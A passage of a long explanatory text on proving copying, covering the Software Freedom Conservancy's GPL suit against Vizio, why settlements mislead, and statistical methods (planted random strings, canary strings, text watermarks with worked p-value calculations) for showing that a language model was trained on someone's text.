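The Conservancy's case against the television maker Vizio avoids Hellwig's problem because the Conservancy sued as a customer and does not claim to have written any of the code. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, and that this contract gives everyone who buys a Vizio television a right to the source code.

The dispute goes back to March 2018, when an employee bought a Vizio television. Linux and BusyBox were easy to find in it because both contain text that identifies them, as Denver Gingerich, the Conservancy's compliance director, explains in *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a 2026 talk.

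Getting the source code was much harder. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad industry* traces the dispute through the court documents. The Conservancy wrote to Vizio in August 2018, and Vizio promised the code by the end of the year. Vizio delivered a first version in January 2019, and the Conservancy replied with a detailed report on what was missing. This happened six times, and according to the complaint, none of the versions would fully compile. After a conference call that included the chip supplier, Vizio sent one more hopeful email in January 2020 and then stopped answering. In July 2021 the Conservancy bought three newer models and found the same software in them, again without source code. It sued that October, asking for the source code but no money.

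Vizio has since supplied another version, but whether it is "complete" is still open to argument. Gingerich lists eight kernel modules that are on the television but missing from the source code. Most of them are labelled as under the GPL, though he expects Vizio to dispute what the label means. Some of the files Vizio did supply begin with a notice calling them confidential and proprietary, although they are inside U-Boot, a bootloader under the GPL.

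The instructions are another problem, since version 2 of the GPL counts the scripts for compiling and installing a program as part of its source code. Gingerich compares Vizio's instructions with Samsung's for one of its televisions. Samsung explains how to compile the kernel and BusyBox, copy the results to a USB stick and install them through the television's serial port. Vizio's instructions end after scripts that run for several hours and leave about a million files, with no explanation of what any of them are for.

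The parties spent the first few years in court arguing over whether the Conservancy had the right to sue. Vizio argued that only copyright holders can enforce the GPL, and quoted the Conservancy's president, Kühn, who had publicly said the same. In 2022 a federal judge sent the case back to the California state courts because she found that a promise to supply source code is separate from anything in copyright law. In December 2023 the state judge, Sandy Leal, refused to end the case in Vizio's favour.

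Judge Leal has since made two important rulings. On 23 December 2025 she decided that the licences do not oblige Vizio to let people reinstall modified software on its televisions while ensuring that the televisions still work. *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts, takes this to mean that manufacturers may lock their devices. Software Freedom Conservancy replies in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it never asked for working televisions, only for the code and the installation scripts. It accepts that Vizio's own television programs may stop working after someone installs a modified version. Both readings are possible because the ruling's wording combines reinstallation with keeping the television working.

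Earlier that month the judge had issued a tentative ruling that Vizio did owe the Conservancy the source code, but on 17 February 2026 she left the matter to a jury. As Baker Botts explains, it was unsettled whether a customer can enforce the licence, which depends partly on what the licence's authors intended. The Conservancy also argues that Vizio made it a direct promise, because a menu on the television offers the source code on request and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support. After eight years, part of the case therefore depends on a poorly documented customer-service exchange, and the parties disagree about when it happened and who made the request.

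At trial, the Software Freedom Conservancy will have to prove that there was a contract, that Vizio broke it and that the breach did harm. The trial was first set for 12 January 2026, but the judge took it off her calendar days beforehand because an older case needed more time (Kühn 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). The next date was 10 August 2026. In April, Baker Botts also gave August as the trial month, citing the Conservancy's page about the case. The Conservancy has since changed the date on that page to "late 2026" and still describes the case as ongoing. The trial therefore appears to have slipped again, and no verdict or settlement had been reported as of early December 2026.

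Such a case can be resolved faster. In Germany, Sebastian Steck sued the router maker AVM as a customer, with the Conservancy's support, and received the complete source code he had asked for. Gingerich estimates that this took two or three years from the discovery of the violation.

### Why settlements say little about accuracy

Most GPL disputes never reach court. Linux Today's *GPL Passes Acid Test in German Court*, a digest of the Linux.com article, reports that Welte found more than a hundred violations in two and a half years, and he is known for only a few court cases. The usual course seems to have been a warning letter followed by a signed promise and a payment, as in D-Link's first dispute. An accused company has good reasons to settle, because it can check the finding in its own product, and publishing source code that belongs to other people anyway is cheaper than a lawsuit.

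Settled cases are a selected sample, so they don't show that the accusations were nearly always right. Suppose an enforcer writes to 100 companies and is wrong about ten of them. Those ten reply that they have a commercial licence, or that the offer of source code is in the manual. The enforcer apologises, and the exchange is never made public. Of the other 90, perhaps 80 settle and a few go to court over some point of law. The public record then contains about 80 successes and no mistakes, and it would look much the same if the enforcer had been wrong about only one company in 100.

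The false alarms sent to gpl-violations.org and the MuPDF customers on Duan and colleagues' list of suspects suggest that wrong accusations would be common if enforcers did not check first. A list of court cases would not include either kind of mistake. Settlements can also hide wrong accusations, because a company that has done nothing wrong may pay a small sum to end a claim.

Contested cases are also a poor sample. D-Link disputed the licence's enforceability and a bill of less than 3,000 euros, while VMware disputed who had written which code. Companies with no defence on the facts or the law tend to settle, so judges mostly decide arguable cases. Measuring how often a method accuses the wrong company requires testing it on products whose contents are already known, as Hemel and colleagues did with their ten programs.

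People accusing AI developers cannot expect the same results as the software licence enforcers. Welte could look inside the router before he wrote his letter, and Sitecom could comply by publishing some files. A developer that admits to training on a book cannot remove the book from the model nearly as easily, so it has much more reason to fight the claim.

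## Planting random strings before publication

People can plant evidence in their work before publishing it, so that they can detect copying later. Mapmakers have long added streets or towns that don't exist, and dictionary editors have added invented words, so that anyone who copies the whole work copies the invention too. Futurism recounts how Dictionary.com copied "esquivalience", a word that lexicographers had made up as bait. The programming bug that exposed Avant!'s copying worked the same way, although it was accidental.

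A mapmaker can easily detect copying when a false street appears on another map. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* that detection is harder with a language model, which combines a great many sources. Usually the most an owner can hope for is a somewhat lower loss on the invented text, and nobody knows what the loss would have been if the model hadn't been trained on it. If a computer picks the text at random, the owner can estimate that loss from the strings it could have picked but didn't.

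The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a set of candidate strings, such as all nine-digit numbers.
2. Draw one at random, and record the set, the draw and the planned test.
3. Publish the string inside the document.
4. When a new model comes out, measure its loss on the planted string and on other candidates, and see where the planted one ranks.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to every article, in page code that browsers do not display. Researchers call such a string a canary or a copyright trap.

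Without the record in step 2, the developer can argue in cross-examination that the publisher planted fifty strings and reported the best one, or chose the alternatives after seeing their scores. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes leaving the details under seal with a third party.

### Why the false positive rate is at most k/N

Suppose there are N candidate strings, and the test is positive if the planted string is among the k with the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that its false positive rate is then at most k/N.

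Take any model that the developer trained without the string. Its losses put the N candidates in a fixed order, and at most k of them can be in the first k places. (Tied strings should all take the worst of the places they share.) The owner drew the string blindly, so each candidate is equally likely to be the planted one. Therefore

P(planted string is in the first k places) = (number of candidates in the first k places)/N ≤ k/N

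This holds for every model the developer might have trained without the string, so it also holds on average over them.

The model may well give lower losses to some strings than to others, such as numbers that look like dates or telephone numbers. This doesn't bias the test, because the owner drew the string at random without knowing which strings those were, and so was no more likely than chance to pick one.

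The test's randomness comes from the owner's draw, not from repeated training runs, so the owner needs only one model and no knowledge of the rest of the training data. The test still works if the model happens to have an unusually low loss on a particular text it never trained on. A random draw will seldom pick that text, whereas another way of choosing could pick it, and so lead to a false accusation, every time.

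One of the proof's two assumptions is that the owner drew the planted text uniformly at random from a set of candidates. A publisher breaks this assumption by asking an editor to think of a "random" phrase, or by discarding the first few draws because they look ugly. The candidates can be any text, including ordinary sentences. Meeus and colleagues used passages written by a language model, and Zhang and colleagues object that this work gave no limit on the false positive rate. An owner who prefers such passages can meet the assumption by generating a thousand of them and drawing one at random.

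The other assumption is that the random draw doesn't affect anything else in the training data. Harry Potter's name would violate this assumption even if J. K. Rowling had drawn it from a list, because reviews and fan pages repeat it. A hidden number is safer because readers don't see it and so don't quote it.

Other websites may still copy the whole page, including the string. A positive result then shows that the developer used the article, but not where the developer got it. To find out, the owner can use a different random string in each place they publish the article. A publisher could then in principle show that a developer used the file behind its paywall and not a free version.

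### Two worked examples

If a publisher compares its planted string with 999 others sampled from the same set and the planted string has the lowest loss, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. The publisher must include its own string in the count. Reporting only the share of alternatives with a lower loss would give a p-value of zero, which no finite test can justify.

Now suppose that the publisher has planted twenty strings, each from a separate draw, and that three of them rank in the top 1% of their candidates. If the developer did not use the publisher's pages, each string has at most a 1% chance of ranking so high. The probability of three or more is

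1 − (0.99^20 + 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 + 190 × 0.01² × 0.99^18) = 1 − (0.8179 + 0.1652 + 0.0159) ≈ 0.001

So the evidence is as strong as in the first example, even though seventeen of the twenty strings missed the threshold. Testing several strings together is useful when each one leaves only a faint trace. Two strings in the top 1% would give a p-value of about 0.017, and four would give about 0.00004.

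The publisher has to choose the number of strings and the 1% threshold before looking at any scores, because trying several thresholds and reporting the best result would invalidate the calculation.

### When the API returns only text

Both examples need log-probabilities for text that the tester submits, and Weinberg lists APIs that return only text as an unsolved problem.

The proof works with any way of ranking the candidates, not only by loss, provided that the tester treats them all alike. The simplest way is to give the model the words just before the planted number and see whether it writes the number. A hundred attempts can produce at most a hundred different numbers out of a billion, so the chance that a model that was not trained on the planted text writes the right one is at most one in ten million.

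Getting the model to reproduce the string would therefore be excellent evidence, but it takes much stronger memorisation than a low loss does. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on text into which they had inserted passages a controlled number of times. For Wikipedia passages in one of their larger models, the loss was measurably lower after four copies, but the model reproduced significantly more of the text only after sixteen.

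Questions about invented facts are easier for a model to answer than a request for a random number. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, made up a dish named Heritage Pie. They drew its country of origin and three ingredients from lists of plausible answers, which made it an Argentine dessert of pheasant, okra and papaya. They generated many differently worded documents about the pie, trained a model on them and asked it about each fact 100 times. The model answered correctly 76.5% of the time, far above chance.

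The k/N bound applies here too. If the owner draws a country from a list of 50 and the model's most frequent answer is the right one, the p-value is 1/50. If the owner draws four facts separately, each from a list of 50, and the model's most frequent answer is right for all four, the p-value is (1/50)⁴, or about one in six million.

But Cui and colleagues tested this under very favourable conditions. They took a model with 7 billion parameters that had finished its main training and trained it further on 100 million tokens, with 1,000 documents about the pie mixed in. Those documents made up about half a per cent of the added data, a larger share than any single publisher could expect to have in a commercial developer's collection.

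An owner who plants facts without a random draw has to measure how often systems that never used the data give the planted answer. For chatbots that search a database, *SentinelRAG* (2026) reports that a scheme built on real names set off false alarms in up to 29% of queries to unmarked databases, while one built on invented names did so in at most 1%.

### How many copies it takes

A model trained on a random string only once will usually show no sign of it, whereas a compiler copies an error message into a binary unchanged, so one copy is enough for an investigator.

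Meeus and colleagues tested this on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that its developers were training on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and computer code. They added trap passages to thousands of out-of-copyright books, one passage per book, and varied its length and the number of times it appeared. For comparison, they generated similar passages and kept them out of the training data. Their best test divided CroissantLLM's loss on a passage by another model's loss on it, to allow for passages that are simply easy to predict. These are its AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

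| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the last figure is high enough to be much use, and reaching it takes 100,000 tokens of trap text, slightly more than the average length of the books, which no novelist would accept. But a news site with thousands of pages could hide one copy of a trap on each page. Less predictable traps also worked better. For the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

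Two existing tests could barely detect the books without traps, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524, although one of the tests had earlier reached 0.86 on another model.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, did draw their string at random and compare it with many alternatives, as in the procedure above. They appended the string to a few hundred documents and trained small models on 100 million tokens. Detection improved as more documents carried the string, but only marginally beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped, because the loss is an average over the string's tokens. An average over more tokens varies less from one random string to the next, so an unusually low loss stands out more.

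The researchers also tried a mark that leaves the visible text unchanged. They replaced Latin letters at random with identical-looking letters from other alphabets, choosing separately for each word in the vocabulary. Readers don't notice the change, but the model receives a common word as a sequence of rare fragments. With enough documents, this mark was about as strong as a 20-character random string. Unlike random strings, though, it becomes weaker when many publishers use it. Most words have only a few possible lookalike spellings, so once several owners use the method, nearly all of these spellings appear in the training data and the planted ones no longer stand out.

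To get evidence from a very large model, Wei and colleagues used strings that nobody had planted. Programmers often paste hashes, which are random-looking checksums, into online discussions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, has mostly public training data, so the researchers could count how often each hash appeared there. They then compared BLOOM's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same length.

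Hashes that appeared at least 90 times were reliably detectable at a false positive rate of 5%. Some of the longest, with 128 characters, stood out by more than ten standard deviations after only 12 appearances. Two others appeared many times but gave weak results, and nearly all of their appearances were repetitions within a single document. An owner should therefore spread the copies over many pages.

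Ninety copies may not be enough today. Wei and colleagues found that a fixed number of copies became harder to detect as they enlarged the training data, and Wei, Godbole and colleagues saw the same in their Hubble models. BLOOM's training data contained 341 billion tokens, whereas Wei, Godbole and colleagues put the training data of Llama 3, a 2024 model, at 15 trillion. If only the string's share of the data mattered, 90 copies in BLOOM's data would correspond to about 4,000 in Llama 3's. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, so the number required is probably lower for the largest ones, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

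Timing also matters. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. Passages inserted only in the last quarter were easier to recover than those spread throughout training.

### Getting past the filters

Developers remove repeated text before training because it wastes computing power and tends to make models worse. This is a serious problem for traps, which depend on repetition. It does not affect the k/N bound, since a string that never reaches the model cannot raise the rate of false accusations above chance. But a developer may delete the string and keep the article, which is another reason a negative result is weak evidence that the article was not used.

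Much of the filtering compares whole documents, so it easily misses a short string repeated in otherwise different articles. Some developers also delete repeated passages, typically those that match for at least 50 tokens in a row. That filter would miss a 10-character string but would probably catch the 100-token traps in CroissantLLM's training data.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, avoided this by making every copy slightly different. They put ten copies of a 100-token trap into each of 100 books and gave CroissantLLM extra training on them. The AUC was 0.90 with identical copies, 0.87 with four tokens changed in each copy and 0.68 with 32 changed, against 0.59 for a trap that appeared only once. With the four changes spaced evenly, the longest run that two copies shared averaged about 41 tokens, under the limit of 50, and the AUC was 0.86. These scores come from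 extra training on a small set of books and are much higher than the same number of copies would give in the main phase.

A developer who is looking for traps is harder to get past. Cui and colleagues built a simple filter that flags phrases which are both unusually frequent and unusually easy or hard to predict. They tried it, along with two standard filters, on a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Mark | Filter for repeated passages | Filter for near-identical documents | Filter aimed at marks |
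|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of a random 10-character string | Survives | Survives | Caught |
| 25 copies of a 100-token passage | About half removed | Survives | Caught |
| 25 different texts about one invented fact | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The invented facts do best because they read like ordinary text. But for the same reason, people might repeat what a page says about an Argentine pheasant pie, and the second assumption would then fail. Cui and colleagues would hide the text from visitors.

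Meeus and colleagues hid a trap in an invisible element of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler behind the large public archive Common Crawl, collected it. A developer's later cleaning steps could still drop invisible text, and converting lookalike letters back to ordinary ones would entirely remove a mark made with them.

Weinberg's *SIGIL* is the most optimistic work on hidden marks. He proposes marks that human readers would overlook, such as a rare word, an odd technical phrase or an identifier in a code comment. He reports an overall AUC of 0.892, which falls only to 0.864 when the developer paraphrases everything. But he did not train or query any models. His 36,000 trials are simulations in which a formula adds a bonus to the scores of "trained" models, with the size of the bonus based on estimates from earlier research. The results therefore mostly reflect those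 assumptions. The 73.4% detection rate used earlier to illustrate how a test changes the odds comes from the same simulator, so it is not a measurement of how well planted marks work.

### Strings that ask developers to stay away

Benchmark creators, by contrast, plant strings because they want developers to find the documents containing them and leave those documents out of the training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks from 2022, includes the same long string of characters in every task.

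Many developers have evidently not filtered it out. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that five models released between 2023 and 2025 can reproduce the string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Coincidence is not a realistic explanation for strings of this kind. *AgentFairBench* (2026) calculates that its own canary, which has 28 characters with 16 possible values each, would be expected to appear about 2 × 10⁻²² times in a trillion characters of random text.

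So the string was in the training data, but the test questions may not have been. Other benchmarks include the BIG-bench string, and people writing about AI evaluation have put it in their blog posts. This violates the second assumption, which rules out such influence on other documents.

Gemini 3 Pro is an example. Google's Dave Orr has said that the company removes text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not the canary string is there, instead of filtering by canary. If this works as he describes, a Gemini model would probably know the string from blog posts without ever having trained on the questions. The LessWrong post argues that this method is weaker than filtering by canary because it lets through discussions of the tests, while Orr thinks it is stronger.

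A model's recall of the test itself is better evidence that it was trained on the test than its recall of the canary. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a check of 19 BIG-bench tasks, in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four. Recall of the canary alone could not have distinguished those four tasks from the other fifteen.

Failing to find the string does not show that a model never saw the benchmark. *AgentFairBench* warns that a model may have learned the questions from a paraphrase that never contained its canary string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the method depends on developers knowing about the strings and acting on them. A developer who wants to cheat on a benchmark can delete the string and keep the answers.

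### Reddit's test post

In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and three companies that collect data from Google's search results. According to PPC Land's *Reddit sues data scrapers and Perplexity over unauthorized content access*, Reddit had created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's engine was returning the post's contents. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) compares this to catching bank robbers with marked banknotes.

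If Reddit's allegations are true, this is strong evidence that Perplexity obtained the post from Google's results, directly or through a supplier. It is not evidence of training, because nobody trains a large model on a new post and deploys it within hours. Perplexity's system must have looked the post up. PPC Land separately reported that Perplexity denies training AI models at all.

Reddit does not need to prove training, because it claims that the defendants got round technical barriers protecting its content, which American copyright law forbids. Its case is weaker on who collected the content. Reddit alleges that Perplexity, one or more of the other defendants, or both did so, relying partly on the fact that SerpApi, another defendant, advertises Perplexity as a customer.

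To test whether a model was trained on its posts, Reddit would have to leave a random string online until a new model came out, then rank the string with the model's search switched off. Reddit would also need far more than one post.

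## Watermarking the wording of a text

A developer who notices a random string in an article can delete it and train on the rest. Removing the mark is much harder if it is a watermark, a pattern in the article's choice of words that depends on a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting.

### Green words

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) explains the best-known scheme for recognising AI-written text, devised by John Kirchenbauer and others. The owner has a language model rewrite the text one token at a time. Before each token, a program combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which picks part of the vocabulary, often a quarter or a half, as "green". The program then raises the scores of the green tokens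 a little, so that the model chooses them more often when several words would do.

The green list changes with the preceding words. "Mass" may be green after one phrase and not after another, so readers can't spot the watermark by looking for overused words. But anyone with the key can recreate every list and count the green tokens.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, applied the scheme to a school science question about what affects an object's acceleration, with half the vocabulary green. An unmarked rewrite had 47% green tokens, while a strongly marked one, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", had 73%. The scheme works less well on mathematics and code, where there is often only one sensible next token.

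### Counting green words in a model's answers

A model trained on the rewritten text learns which words tend to follow which, so in the same contexts it picks green words slightly more often than chance. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that this effect is detectable and called it radioactivity, a term from earlier work on marked images. The model does not learn the key, and the green list after one phrase does not predict the list after another, so the tester has to prompt the model into contexts that occur in the marked text, for example by asking the questions in a marked dataset.

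The tester collects the answers and counts the green tokens. If g of T tokens are green, and γ is the share expected by chance, then

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number if the key has nothing to do with the model. Suppose γ is 0.25 and 2,700 of 10,000 tokens are green. The number expected by chance is 2,500, with a standard deviation of 43.3, so z is about 4.6 and the p-value is about 2 in a million. If 270 of 1,000 tokens were green, the share would be the same, but z would be about 1.5 and the p-value about 0.07.

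The formula assumes that each token is a separate draw, and repeated phrases break this assumption. After the same preceding words, a given word is either always green or never green. Suppose a chatbot uses the same stock phrase in 300 answers. A given word in that phrase has a one in four chance of being green, and if it is, it adds 300 green tokens. If a quarter of the other 9,700 tokens are green, as expected by chance, the total is 2,725 and the p-value is about one in ten million. Fernandez and colleagues found an unmarked text of 256 tokens that had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because of repeated phrases.

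The corrected test counts each combination of preceding words and next word only once, and it uses the exact binomial probability instead of the approximate formula. On 100,000 Wikipedia texts tested with ten keys each, it raised false alarms about as often as it should.

Testing a model requires another rule, because the tester's prompts may contain marked text and the model may copy from them. Sander and colleagues therefore ignore any token whose preceding words appear in the prompt. Without this rule, the average p-value for models that had never been trained on marked text was below 10⁻³⁰. With it, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give.

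### Radioactivity in practice

In the 2024 experiments, Sander and colleagues had one model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, marked some of them, and fine-tuned a second model on the whole set. Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller dataset after the main phase. They tested the second model using only its answers. When they could prompt it with the marked texts, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ even if just 1% of the fine-tuning data was marked. When they couldn't, they needed at least 10% to be marked. A publisher has its own texts to prompt with, but a chatbot company may not know which of its chatbot's answers a rival collected.

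The test covered 600,000 tokens, which makes it extremely sensitive. With γ at 0.25, a green share of just under 25.4% gives a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. A small mistake in counting could produce a shift of that size, so the rules about repetition matter a great deal.

In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs fewer answers. The method, TRACE, uses a second model to estimate how many plausible choices there were for each word in an answer, and scores only the words with the most choices. They marked four datasets with SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, and fine-tuned three models on each. All 12 tests reached the 5% threshold, and the smallest p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁷².

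That last number cannot be taken literally. The researchers also ran the test on 12 models without marked training data and found no false alarms, but six of the p-values were 0.98 or higher. On such models, a sound test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one in fifty should be that high. This suggests that the formula understates how much the score varies by chance. The error favoured the developer here, but with another key it could go against the developer.

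Marked text stands out in fine-tuning data because the pool is small. In a 2025 study, Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, replacing 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training batches with marked benchmark questions. With four marked batches, the model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose by 4.3 percentage points and the watermark test gave a p-value of 0.001. With eight, the score rose by 9.5 points and the p-value fell to about 3 in a million.

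However, this test requires the model's most likely next token at every position in the marked questions, which many APIs don't reveal. If the suspect model and the rewriting model divide text into tokens differently, the tester can score only the tokens they share.

### Published and unpublished versions

If the API gives probabilities for submitted text, the owner can use a more sensitive test based on perplexity instead of counts of green words. In *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025), the owner makes several rewritten versions of each document, each with its own key, publishes one and keeps the others private. The tester computes the model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2.

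For each document, d is the perplexity of the published version minus the average perplexity of the private ones. Over n documents, the test statistic is

t = (mean of d) / (standard deviation of d / √n)

A strongly negative t means that the model predicts the published wording better than equivalent wording that cannot have been in its training data. Comparing versions of the same document keeps differences in difficulty between documents from hiding this effect.

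Rastogi and colleagues tried this on Pythia, an open model with a billion parameters. They continued its training on 6.7 billion tokens, into which they had inserted 1,000 marked questions from each of four benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and no benchmark made up more than 0.001% of the tokens. The p-values were:

| Test | TriviaQA | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 0.00012 | 0.00028 | 0.0007 | 0.0000066 |
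| STAMP with unmarked rewrites | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| PaCoST | 0.0016 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Dataset inference | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

PaCoST compares a model's confidence on the original questions with its confidence on rewritten ones. Models tend to prefer machine-written text whether or not they have seen it, which weakens the comparison. A simple word-counting classifier could usually tell the originals from the rewrites, but it could hardly tell STAMP's published versions from its private ones. Dataset inference combines weak signals from a whole collection, and in this case it needed unseen questions from the same benchmark for comparison.

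STAMP's result is impressive for text seen only once, but Llama 3's training data was more than 2,000 times larger than the 6.7 billion tokens used to train Pythia. The signal weakened as Rastogi and colleagues enlarged the training data, although it levelled off after about 4 billion tokens.

The p-values may also be too small. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, drew 1,000 random sets of keys and ran STAMP on models that had never seen the marked text. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the real rate reached 15.8%. A model may by chance give higher probability to the wording that one key favours, and this affects every document marked with that key. Rastogi and colleagues had found no false alarms in 30 such tests, but they tried only one choice of keys per dataset.

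The owner can avoid this by choosing the published version of each document separately and at random. With four private versions, the published one then has at most a one in five chance of having the lowest loss, for the same reason as with a planted random string. Out of 1,000 documents, the published version would have the lowest loss in about 200 by chance, and a count of 240 would give a p-value below 0.001.

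### Testing the key against other keys

Huang and colleagues designed their own watermark so that its false positive rate does not depend on any assumption about how the model writes. They take the moderately common words in a dataset (about 450, which form some 100,000 pairs) and draw 250 pairs at random as the secret key. GPT-5 then edits the dataset so that the two words of a key pair appear together more often. For example, in "Which activity would help protect the natural habitats of animals?" it added the words "people" and "planet", and replaced "activity" with "action" and "animals" with "wildlife".

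To test a model, the researchers send it the same request for a quiz question 20,000 times. For every possible pair of words, they measure how strongly the two go together in the answers, subtract the same measure for the original dataset, and note whether the difference exceeds a threshold. They then check whether a larger share of the pairs in the watermark's key exceed the threshold than of other pairs.

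Suppose 10% of all pairs pass. A random set of 250 would contain about 25 passing pairs. If the key contains 40, the p-value is the share of all possible 250-pair keys that contain at least 40, which is about 0.002. Huang and colleagues prove that such a test, called a randomisation test, gives false positives no more often than its threshold allows, whatever model produced the answers and however repetitive they are. This holds as long as the owner drew the key at random and the answers don't depend on it.

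They fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on each of three marked benchmarks, using five keys. They detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% threshold. With the same number of queries, TRACE detected it in 36 runs, and counting green words in the answers detected it in only 10. The datasets had 1,000 short questions each, far less marked text than Sander and colleagues used in 2024.

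### How much marked text it takes

| Method | Marked share of training data | What the tester used | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green words in answers (Sander and colleagues, 2024) | 1% of fine-tuning data | About 10,000 answers | Average p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| TRACE (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | All fine-tuning data | Fewer than 1,000 answers | 12 of 12 tests |
| Word pairs (Huang and colleagues) | All fine-tuning data | 20,000 answers | 58 of 60 runs |
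| Word pairs, diluted | 3.3% of fine-tuning data | 20,000 answers | 4 of 4 models |
| Word pairs, diluted further | 0.7% of fine-tuning data | 20,000 answers | 2 of 4 models |
| Green words in predictions (Sander and colleagues, 2025) | 4 of 10,000 batches, from scratch | Most likely next token throughout the questions | 2 of 3 benchmarks |
| STAMP (Rastogi and colleagues) | Under 0.001% of continued training | Probability of every token in all versions | 4 of 4 benchmarks |

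The two diluted results are medians over five keys. The two models that still showed the mark at 0.7% were the larger ones.

A company that sells a specialised dataset for fine-tuning could well supply 0.7% of a customer's data, but a newspaper could not supply that share of the main training data. For Llama 3, 0.7% of the 15 trillion training tokens is about 100 billion, while ten million articles of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion. Of these methods, only STAMP and the test of predictions have worked on anything like the main phase of training, and both need more than plain text from the API.

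### Keeping and dating the key

All these calculations assume that the owner fixed the key before the developer trained the model. An owner who picked the key afterwards could get a p-value of 2 in a million without having marked anything, because trying half a million random keys on the same 10,000 tokens would, on average, turn up about one with a z of 4.6 or more.

The owner therefore needs proof of the date. One way to get it is to compute a cryptographic checksum of the key and the marked files on the day of publication and deposit it with a notary. The checksum doesn't reveal the key, but if the owner later presents the key and files in court, anyone can confirm that they match it.

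Until then the key must stay secret. A developer who had it could find the green words and replace them. Someone else who had it could publish text with the owner's mark, which a developer might innocently train on. The other side's expert will need the key to check the count, so it makes sense to use a separate key for each collection or year and disclose only one at trial. TRACE distinguished two datasets marked with different keys in a model fine-tuned on both.

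Zhang and colleagues, who proved the bound for random strings, treat the key as a random string spread through the text. But people quote sentences, and if hundreds of websites repeat a marked passage, a model can learn the pattern even if its developer never used the owner's copy.

### What marking costs, and how a developer can undo it

To watermark the wording of a text, its owner has to publish a machine's rewrite of it. Rastogi and colleagues asked 40 researchers to judge watermarked abstracts of their own papers. Four preferred the new version, 24 found it acceptable, 11 wanted minor edits and one wanted major ones. Such rewriting is tolerable for a technical abstract, but few novelists or columnists would agree to it.

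Rewriting can also change the meaning. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, an AI judge found that the correct answer survived in 82% of MMLU questions with the green-word method, 84% with SynthID and 96% with word pairs. Part of this gap arises because the first two methods need control over each token, which GPT-5's API doesn't allow, so the researchers had to use a much smaller model for them.

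Watermarking the wording does not help with text that is already public. A publisher can mark a new edition, but the developer may have the old one.

Developers can also weaken the mark, deliberately or not. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model a second time, on unmarked text written by people, the p-value from a test using the model's weights rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. When Huang and colleagues randomly deleted words from marked MMLU questions, the p-value for word pairs rose from about 0.00002 to 0.008. A developer can remove the mark by having another model completely rewrite every document, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that their method withstands this.

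A single distinctive error message in a binary can be evidence, even if the programmer prepared nothing. One word in four is green by chance, so a single green word is not evidence, and the judge has to rely on a count of green words, a key and a formula. But the owner of a properly drawn key knows the false positive rate in advance, while the programmer has to search other programs for coincidences.

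## Testing documents and collections that were never marked

Most disputes concern text that its owner published years ago without marking it. A novelist whose book came out in 1997 has no secret key and no list of alternative strings she could have planted.

Documents that were never marked can still be tested for in two ways. Membership inference asks whether one particular text was in the training data, and dataset inference asks this about a whole collection. Both look for signs that the model predicts the text better than it would have without training on it. A planted string is chosen at random, so the tester can compare it with strings that could have been chosen but weren't. For an ordinary novel, the tester has to find a suitable comparison herself, and this causes most of the difficulty.

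### Scoring a single text

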